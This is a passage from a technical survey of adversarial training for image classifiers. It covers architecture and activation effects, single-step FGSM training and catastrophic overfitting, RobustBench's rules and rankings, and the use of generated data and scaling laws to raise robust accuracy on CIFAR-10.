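Pang and colleagues trained several architectures with PGD-AT and the baseline settings described in the previous section:

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 54.01% | 48.72% |
| DPN-26 | 83.67% | 53.88% | 48.50% |
| GoogLeNet | 83.97% | 53.76% | 48.73% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 56.22% | 51.58% |
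| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

Moving from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack by more than three points. Doubling the width of WRN-34-10 added only 1.1 points under AutoAttack and required roughly four times as much computation.

TRADES benefited even less from the extra width. Pang and colleagues compared seven pairs of TRADES networks, with the networks in each pair differing only in their width factor, 10 or 20. The wider network's accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.95 points lower to 0.59 points higher. The best value of β may depend on the width, but these experiments don't test that.

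Size explains only part of the differences between architectures. Pang and colleagues selected a group of networks with comparable parameter counts, and DenseNet-121 scored 3.1 points higher than ResNet-18 in that group under AutoAttack. The other three networks of similar size in the table scored almost the same as ResNet-18. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Pang and colleagues note that DenseNet uses memory efficiently but may take longer to classify an image.

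The same is true of much larger networks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) studies block layout, activation function, depth and width, and uses the results to design new residual networks. One of these, with 147 million parameters, reached 61.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a percentage point above the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. That comparison includes a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters.

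Poor training settings can cancel the benefit of a larger network. With the weight decay that Mądry et al. and the original TRADES code used, WRN-34-10 scored barely higher under AutoAttack than ResNet-18 with the recommended value. With the smallest of the three common values, the wide network scored two points below the small one. So if a new method on an 18-layer network matches an older result on a wide network, the older network's training settings may be the reason.

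### Smooth activation functions

The activation function is also part of the architecture. ReLU returns $\max(0, z)$, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. Softplus, in its basic form $\ln(1 + e^z)$, has a similar shape but bends gradually. Smoother activations make the network's gradients change less abruptly between nearby images, which should help the training attack find damaging perturbations.

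Replacing ReLU with Softplus raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10 from 53.58% to 54.30%. On WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 56.60% to 56.44%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.19% to 52.70%. For TRADES on the two wide networks at 8/255, the swap changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 0.2 points either way. Pang and colleagues concluded that smooth activations help more when a network lacks capacity.

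The differences are small, so this conclusion needs more support. Smoothness alone is not sufficient, since GELU is also smooth but scored 52.21% on ResNet-18, worse than ReLU. Pang and colleagues noticed that functions with negative outputs tended to do worse on CIFAR-10. GELU, unlike Softplus, has some negative outputs.

### A mismatched baseline for TRADES

Rice et al. describe the TRADES network as WRN-28-10, but the TRADES paper specifies WRN-34-10 and credits the choice to Mądry et al. Mądry et al. describe a network with five residual units, which matches WRN-34-10 because five blocks per group make 34 layers.

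WRN-28-10 has one fewer block in each group than WRN-34-10. It has 36.5 million parameters, about 9.7 million (roughly a fifth) fewer. This probably has little effect on robust accuracy, since quadrupling the parameters from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 added only about one percentage point.

The mismatch doesn't undermine Rice et al.'s conclusion that PGD-AT with early stopping can match TRADES. If their network had 28 layers, PGD-AT matched TRADES with a smaller network. The 28 may also be an error in the text. But anyone who relies on the description, trains WRN-28-10 with a new method and compares the result with the published TRADES score would put the new method at a slight disadvantage.

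### Gains that depend on the network

Some methods improve robustness on an 18-layer network but do little for a wide one. Gonçalves and colleagues tested their own module, A3, and seven earlier techniques that researchers can add to an existing network. Many of these filter or rescale the network's internal signals. They ran all the tests themselves, with the same attack budget and number of epochs.

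Two of the earlier techniques, CAS and CIFS, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on both networks and with every training method. The table gives the changes for the other six, in percentage points, compared with the same network without the technique. MART is the older 10-step training method from the previous section.

| Addition | PGD-AT, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT, WRN-34-10 | MART, ResNet-18 | MART, WRN-34-10 |
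|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSR | +1.64 | +0.62 | +0.28 | +0.64 |
| FPCM | +1.86 | −0.82 | −2.42 | +0.85 |
| RiFT | +1.93 | +0.56 | +0.43 | +1.13 |
| EMFF | +1.56 | +0.92 | −0.27 | +1.43 |
| FTA2C | +1.14 | −0.08 | −0.19 | +0.67 |
| A3 | +3.00 | +3.44 | +1.41 | +2.08 |

With PGD-AT, all five earlier techniques in the table helped the wide network less than they helped ResNet-18, and two made it slightly worse. FPCM, which adjusts the low- and high-frequency parts of the signal, went from a gain of nearly two points on ResNet-18 to a loss of 0.8 on the wide network. A paper that tested FPCM only on ResNet-18 could have presented it as a clear improvement to adversarial training. A3 held up better, though it is the group's own method.

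Wide networks do not always have less to gain. With MART, every addition in the table did better on WRN-34-10 than on ResNet-18, and FPCM went from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.85. The wide-network result for RiFT with MART is doubtful, because all seven of its CIFAR-10 figures are identical to those for RiFT with TRADES. The benefit of an addition therefore depends on both the network and the training method. Many of the differences are below one point, and the tables give one figure per setting with no spread between runs, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

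Some additions also increase the network's capacity. FTA2C adds 10.7 million parameters to ResNet-18, which nearly doubles its size and increases its computation by 31%. It adds about the same number to WRN-34-10, but there this is only 24% more parameters and 10% more computation. FTA2C's 1.14-point gain on ResNet-18 could come partly from the larger network. A fairer baseline would be a plain network with as many parameters as the modified one. A3 avoids most of this problem because it adds only 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18 and 0.41 million to WRN-34-10.

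Weak baselines are another concern. On WRN-34-10, Gonçalves et al.'s plain PGD-AT result is 48.18%, against Pang et al.'s 52.19%, a gap about as large as the one on ResNet-18 discussed in the previous section. Adding A3 raised Gonçalves et al.'s result to 51.62%, still slightly below Pang et al.'s plain PGD-AT. An addition that compensates for a weak baseline may not help a better-trained network, whatever its size.

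Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast training method should work across datasets and architectures without new tuning. They keep their own method's settings fixed throughout and use a single configuration from earlier work for each competitor. For every combination of dataset and network, they divide each method's accuracy under AutoAttack by the best method's, which makes it easy to see when a method does well on one network and poorly on another. The comparison measures how well each method works without tuning, so a competitor might score higher with settings chosen for each network.

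## Single-step training and its failures near 8/255

Training against FGSM instead of PGD-7 cuts the work per weight update from about eight forward and backward passes to two. For several years FGSM training seemed useless, because the resulting networks had almost no robustness to PGD. In 2020 a small change to the attack made single-step training work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The modified method still fails completely at slightly larger budgets, and later methods have failed at 8/255 in some runs but not others.

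### A robust network in six minutes

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 with a random start. Their attack first shifts each colour value by a random amount η of up to 8 steps in either direction. It then takes one gradient-sign step of size α = 10 and clips the total change to the budget:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

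Suppose a colour value is 120 and raising it increases the loss. From a random start of 115, the step takes it to 125. From a start of 123, it would reach 133, so clipping sets it to 128.

They also shortened training by using half precision for most of the arithmetic and a learning rate that rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 in the first half of the run and falls back to 0 in the second. The table gives averages over three seeds, with 30 epochs for the single-step methods and 40 for PGD-7. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

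| Training attack | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

With 15 epochs, the random-start method still reached 45% in 6.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Mądry et al.'s public code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that difference does not come from using a single step, since PGD-7 with the short schedule and half precision reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The 83-hour run also used a much larger network.

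Wong and colleagues concluded that random-start FGSM was as effective as PGD training, and its result does match the 45.8% that Mądry et al. had published. But when Wong and colleagues ran PGD-7 themselves, on the same network with the same kind of schedule, it scored 4.6 points higher than their best single-step result.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two scores of 0.00% in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two, while the network gets better at resisting the attack it trains on. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is slow and affects only test images.

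Because the collapse also affects training images, detecting it takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack fell. With plain FGSM, this produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 14 points lower than after full training. The same method at the same budget can therefore have a reported robust accuracy of 0% or 39%, depending on the checkpoint used.

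Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one collapse. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the perturbation ball around it, which is 1 when both point the same way. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

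FGSM finds the worst point only if the gradient keeps its direction across the ball. After the collapse, the gradient changes direction within the ball, so the single long step lands on images that are no longer damaging, and training on them does little for robustness. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was high for a step of 6 but dropped sharply for a step of 2 in the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network is robust to perturbations of some sizes but not others.

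Some images contribute more to training collapse than others. Zhao and colleagues divided each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger perturbations on high-confidence images, but a collapse became more likely when they were applied to low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified.

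The reason a random start helps is less clear. Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM's perturbations vary too little, since nearly every colour value moves by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's training perturbations to use the full budget in the same way. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety can't be essential.

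They argued instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Wong et al.'s perturbation has about the same average L2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When they trained with that smaller step and no random start, they got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start, using early stopping for both.

### Just beyond 8/255

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PreActResNet-18 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, in steps of 1/255, and tested each network at its training budget. All the methods did about equally well up to 6/255. Plain FGSM failed above 6/255. FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

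The table shows their results for two budgets, averaged over five runs without early stopping. "Free" training uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. GradAlign, explained below, is their remedy.

| Training method | PGD-50 at 8/255 | PGD-50 at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| "Free" training | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
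| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Apart from plain FGSM, the methods are within five points of each other at 8/255. The evaluation used only 1,000 images, so a gap of a point or two could be noise. Someone who saw only the 8/255 column might reasonably choose random-start FGSM for its speed, without learning that it stops working at 10/255. Even PGD-2 is unreliable at 16/255, where its standard deviation of 14 points means some runs kept much of their robustness and others lost it.

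Even if the threat model stops at 8/255, a failure at 10/255 matters when judging a training method, because the budget at which the method fails changes with other settings, such as the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, random-start FGSM already scored 0% at 8/255. A failure at 10/255 matters less when judging a finished network that has passed a strong test at 8/255.

ImageNet results at 6/255 suggest that chance also affects outcomes near the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% with plain FGSM and 0.1% with the random start, while *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.08% with plain FGSM and 16.49% with the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that repeating their run with different seeds would take too much computing power. Differences in the training setup could also explain the reversal.

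### Gradient alignment and larger noise

GradAlign tackles the turning gradient directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point have different directions:

$$\lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\big]$$

GradAlign's penalty depends on a gradient that training has to differentiate again, which makes it about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. It prevented collapse even at 32/255, although clean accuracy there was only 23%. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is modestly higher than with the random start, at 44.54% against 42.80%.

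N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, changes the training images instead of the loss. With its default settings, it adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes a gradient-sign step of one full budget from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result to the ball:

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \in [-2\varepsilon,\ 2\varepsilon]$$

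At ε = 8, N-FGSM can move a colour value of 120 to anywhere from 96 to 144. It therefore trains on many images outside the 8/255 ball, so "8/255" may describe the largest change only in testing, not in training. De Jorge and colleagues dropped the clipping because it would undo much of the gradient step after strong noise.

N-FGSM's success is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation. Its perturbations are longer on average than those of random-start FGSM, yet it doesn't collapse at budgets where random-start FGSM does. De Jorge and colleagues think the noise itself keeps the loss surface smooth, and their plots of that surface look similar for N-FGSM and GradAlign.

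The balance between noise and step size still matters. With noise of up to 8 and no clipping, a step of 10 gave 49.68% robust accuracy, while a step of 12 gave 0%. At the default noise level, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign across budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using about a third of the compute. PGD-10 was still more robust, and its lead grew with the budget.

N-FGSM needed less tuning than GradAlign on WRN-28-10. De Jorge and colleagues kept N-FGSM's default settings except at a few large budgets, but they had to strengthen GradAlign's penalty on CIFAR-100 and found no competitive GradAlign setting on SVHN at 6/255 or above.

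Raising the training budget while still testing at 8/255 also changes the score. For random-start FGSM, training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 lowered accuracy from 46.08% to zero. For GradAlign, a larger training budget raised robust accuracy from 48.14% to 50.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%. If a comparison omits the training budget or the clean accuracy, GradAlign's gain could appear to have no downside.

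### When half the runs collapse

In 2026 Chao Pan examined the collapse batch by batch in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. He trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 of 100. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

The collapse did not lower clean accuracy. Between two consecutive checkpoints, saved 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step PGD attack also failed to detect the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86% as PGD-10 accuracy fell. The images with the smallest margin between the correct class and its closest rival tended to fail first, which is consistent with Zhao et al.'s finding about low-confidence images.

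Pan also kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates. The averaged network held 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the event. He then moved in small steps along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by about three quarters. The training loss therefore provides almost no signal to steer the optimiser back towards the averaged weights.

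To remedy this, he resets the weights to their running average when PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. He applied the reset to a new single-step method, which adds loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together.

Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. The other two averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, while the collapsed runs scored 7.57% and 7.48%. The mean of all four was 29.1%, which is not close to any single run's score. With the reset, four runs scored between 50.19% and 50.61%, for a mean of 50.45%.

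Whether failed runs are counted changes which method looks better in this comparison. Averaging every run puts the reset 21 points ahead, while dropping the failures puts the unprotected method 0.2 points ahead. A paper that ran the unprotected method once would be equally likely to report about 50.7% or about 7.5%. Even three runs can miss the problem, because a method that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of completing all three without a failure.

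Leaving failed runs out of the average can be justified, because a developer can discard a collapsed network and train another. The average of the remaining runs then describes the network the developer would actually use. But at this failure rate, getting one good network takes two training runs on average, which cancels much of the saving from single-step training. The developer also has to notice the collapse, and one of Pan's collapsed runs still had high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images. Its failure was visible only on the test set.

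The success of all four protected runs is weaker evidence for the reset than it seems, because the reset triggered in only one of them. Another seed had collapsed without protection but finished its protected run without a reset, so something else must explain its survival. Pan reports that just adding measurements during training changes which seeds collapse. He also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

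The clearest support comes from repeating one run with different thresholds. The run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10 points, because the reset came one epoch too late.

Random-start FGSM also collapses more often on longer schedules, according to two groups cited by De Jorge and colleagues. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch experiments, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 42.80% with a standard deviation of 0.58 points. In Pan and Yao's 100-epoch benchmark, which fixes the architecture, schedule and data, the average was almost the same at 43.09%, but the standard deviation was 5.33 points.

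Authors who use a single-step method should report the number of epochs, the checkpoint rule and the score of every run, including those that collapsed. A mean and standard deviation are a poor substitute for the individual scores when the runs fall into two separate groups.

### SORA across datasets and architectures

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues published in June 2026, adjusts the size of the training step to the shape of the loss surface. Like Wong et al.'s method, it starts with a random change of up to 8/255. It then draws a separate step size between zero and a maximum α* for each colour value, and doesn't clip the total change to the ball.

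To set α*, SORA compares the gradient $g$ at the random start with the gradient $g'$ at the perturbed image:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\tfrac{16}{255},\ \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\Big)$$

If the gradient hasn't changed, $v$ is 1 and SORA uses the full 16/255. As the gradient turns away, $v$ falls and the maximum step shrinks, to about 10/255 at $v = 0.5$ and 5/255 at $v = 0$. The weight update already computes nearly everything needed for $g'$, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In practice, SORA uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches.

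The untuned comparison in the previous section covered residual networks, wide residual networks and SENets. SORA was the only single-step method in it that consistently matched or exceeded the best competing accuracy under AutoAttack.

The differences are largest on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a PreActResNet-18 trained with SORA at 8/255 had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one trained with N-FGSM had 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA had 18.56% and N-FGSM had 15.52%. SORA's clean accuracy was also higher on both datasets, by 10.0 and 7.9 points. Fixed settings could put N-FGSM at a disadvantage, but Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for several competitors and found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

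The SORA paper attributes much of the method's success to variety in the step sizes, but its tests on PathMNIST suggest that the adaptive maximum matters more. Removing the random draw barely changed accuracy under PGD-10, from 45.56% to 45.35%, whereas removing the adaptive maximum lowered it to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the maximum stayed at 16/255 for all but a few early batches, so the usual benchmark barely tests the part of SORA that matters most on PathMNIST.

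## RobustBench, extra data and larger models

The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry et al.'s 2017 network. The best entry that uses only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a network no larger than WRN-34-10 scores 58.04%, which accounts for roughly half of that 30-point rise. The rest came from collected or generated images, larger networks and much longer training. The leaderboard fixes the budget and the minimum attack but doesn't restrict training data, network size or training length.

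### What the leaderboard fixes

Croce and colleagues set up the benchmark because the field already had more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and readers often couldn't tell which defences worked. The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and the network's trained weights, which the authors may share privately. It must also meet three restrictions, meant to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust:

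- The network's output must in general have a non-zero gradient with respect to the image. This excludes networks that round their inputs, for example.
- The network must give the same output every time it processes the same image.
- The network may not run an optimization loop while it classifies.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the ranking, but they give priority to reliable testing. In practice, the rules favour adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) states that all competitive entries use it.

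The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, which is lower if some other attack has done better. It ranks networks by the second figure. One network with a component based on differential equations ranks 16th instead of fourth or fifth because its accuracy falls from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once the tester adds perturbations made on the network it was built from. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, since this suggests masked gradients. Xiao et al.'s k-winners-take-all network triggered this warning, and 30 restarts of Square Attack helped cut its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

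Even the budget is not perfectly uniform, since seven entries use 0.031.

The leaderboard has columns for architecture and extra data, and footnotes for other differences. The extra-data label is easy to misread because it generally refers to collected images, not generated ones. The leading network is labelled as using no extra data, although a footnote lists the 300 million synthetic images used to train it. The second entry adds a new operation to that trained network, yet it is labelled as using extra data. The first 37 entries all use extra images, either collected or generated. The best network trained without them ranks 38th, at 58.09%.

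### Half a million extra photographs

Carmon et al. trained the first of these leading networks in 2019. They took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web image collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They labelled these images with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a technique called pseudo-labelling. Their WRN-28-10 scores 59.53%.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, measured how much such images contribute. They trained more than 150 networks, most of them with and without Carmon et al.'s images, and tested them with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks plus a further targeted attack. Each row below changes one thing from the baseline, a WRN-28-10 trained with PGD-AT:

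| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% |
| Weight averaging (τ = 0.995) | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| SiLU activation | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

The extra images added 7.6 points to the baseline, about three times as much as the largest network did. The baseline figures are averages over ten runs with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, and the other rows show the better of two runs on held-out images, so differences of half a point mean little.

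The table also shows that conclusions from one data setting may not hold in the other. MART beat PGD-AT by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 alone but was marginally worse with the extra images. Gowal and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two versions of TRADES that differ only in the loss used by the training attack.

Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a WRN-70-16 to reach 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it. The second result is 6.3 points above Carmon et al.'s. A WRN-28-10 trained with the new recipe reached 62.76%, so about half of the gain came from the recipe and half from a network with seven times as many parameters. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues' WRN-34-20 beat the best earlier one by 3.1 points, and moving to the WRN-70-16 added only 0.3.

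Two papers that both report "500,000 extra images" may have trained on different data. When the group repeated Carmon et al.'s selection with another classifier, robust accuracy rose from 58.41% to 59.12%. Using the 200,000 highest-scoring images gave 57.29%. Using a million gave only 58.89%, probably because the additional images were less likely to show any of the ten classes. Filling 70% of each batch with extra images instead of 50% also raised accuracy, from 58.41% to 59.36%.

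Large networks trained with extra data can still have misleading PGD scores. One WRN-70-16 trained with MART and the additional images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger test. A leaderboard based on PGD-20 would have placed it well ahead of the network that scored 65.87%.

### Generated images

In 2021 several groups replaced the collected photographs with images from diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used 100 million of these images. Its WRN-70-16 has a robust accuracy of 66.10%, just above the 65.87% of the 2020 network trained with real photographs, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 88.74% against 91.10%.

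A PreActResNet-18 trained with the same images reached 58.50%, higher than any listed network trained without collected or generated images, including a WRN-70-16 with 24 times as many parameters. A reader who compared the two networks but missed the footnote might conclude that the smaller one had a far better training method.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost all of the training procedure from an earlier paper by Rebuffi et al. but changed the image generator. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. In a comparable setting, the newer generator has an FID of 1.97 and the older one 3.17, a difference that people can't see. On a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images, 800 epochs and the same batch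 size, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. Most of this gain presumably comes from the better images, but the new generator also produces images of a requested class, so the labels may be better too.

The paper's best WRN-28-10 scored 67.31%, which required much longer training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for networks with the same architecture and batch size. "Best" refers to the checkpoint chosen on held-out images.

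| Generated images | Epochs | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

At 400 epochs, the generated images added about nine points to the best checkpoint. Another 2,000 epochs then added 3.5 points, whereas longer training on CIFAR-10 alone made the network worse. The images had removed robust overfitting almost entirely. The last 3.5 points can't be credited to the data or the schedule separately, because the longer schedule helps only with the additional data.

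Each epoch in these experiments contained 50,000 images, however many had been generated. With 20 million generated images, a fifth of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and the rest from the generator. Over 2,400 epochs, training therefore used each original image about 480 times and each generated one about five times.

Using a larger network also raised accuracy. With a million generated images and 400 epochs, accuracy was 63.35% for WRN-28-10 and 65.54% for the larger WRN-70-16. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%, which put it first on the leaderboard at the time.

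RobustBench separates generated images from extra data. This is reasonable for Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, because they trained their generator on CIFAR-10 alone. But a generator trained on a larger dataset can bring in outside data. On TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet gave a score of 23.40%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, the score was 31.30%, although both experiments added only generated images.

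Later work has mostly kept this recipe. Huang and colleagues add a loss term that pushes the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those of the diffusion model. They use the same published sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images and report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy. Reusing the images makes it easier to attribute a gain to the new term, though the classifier now learns from the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images.

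### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training images. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. With few exceptions, the networks saw each image only once. The simplest formula they fitted that takes image quality into account is

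$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the FID, so better images lower both the cost of having too few of them and the final limit.

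Training takes roughly $7822 \times N \times D$ floating-point operations, so with fixed compute, a larger network means fewer images. In a separate fit to the best result at each level of compute, the best balance between network size and number of images depends on image quality. With the poorest images, the best use of ten times as much compute is a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With one of the better generators, it is a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images.

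By this measure, Wang et al.'s WRN-70-16 was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than Wang et al.'s model. The images also came from a better generator, so the smaller model and additional images may not explain the whole gain.

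Their best network, a WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, with one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated images. Training took more than 10²¹ operations. Applying the compute formula to Wang et al.'s 2,000 epochs gives about 2 × 10²⁰, so the new network needed roughly five times as much computation or more to gain three points.

The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy even with perfect images, close to the group's estimate for human viewers. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, nine orders of magnitude more than for any network in the study, so the figure is better read as a sign that scaling this recipe is impractical than as a forecast. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* presents its own scaling laws for the same problem and notes that the best-performing models are often very large and trained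 by industrial labs with large compute budgets.

### The leaders in 2026

The top of the ranking has barely moved since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust networks at 8/255 in July 2026, none published after 2024. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson et al.'s network as number one. These are the first five entries, with the number of generated images behind each:

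| Rank | Network | Generated images | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 300 million | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 70.69% |

After training, MeanSparse adds an operation that filters the network's internal signals. Bunzel calls the modified network the most robust on the leaderboard because it has the highest AutoAttack score. RobustBench ranks it second because another attack, which replaces the operation with an approximation when computing gradients, lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's. "State of the art at 8/255" can therefore mean 75.28% or 73.71%, depending on whether an author uses the AutoAttack score or the accuracy that determines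 the RobustBench ranking.

Research may be continuing despite the lack of newer entries. Authors have to submit their networks, and a method tested on an 18-layer network with 50,000 images has no chance of entering the top ten, however good it is.

### Do the generated images resemble the test images too closely?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that large synthetic datasets inflate the scores. They compare images by their features, the numbers a neural network uses to represent what a picture shows. Two photographs of similar white horses can have close features even though few of their pixels match. If a generator produces tens of millions of images, some will land very near particular test images, and the classifier effectively trains on near-duplicates of its own exam. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and give three pieces of evidence:

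- Synthetic datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training data is.
- The test images that benefit most from synthetic data have the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar ones, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

The first finding is weak evidence of a problem. If similarity means how close a test image is to its nearest training image, it rises with the size of the dataset, even if every image is a new photograph from the same source. Close matches for most test images are an ordinary benefit of more data. The generator also did not copy the test set, at least in Wang et al.'s case, because it learned only from the training images.

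The second finding fits the argument but has another possible explanation. Typical pictures, such as a side view of a car on a road, have many near neighbours in any large sample and may also be the easiest to make robust through training. Similarity and improvement would then be correlated even if near-duplicates did not cause the gain.

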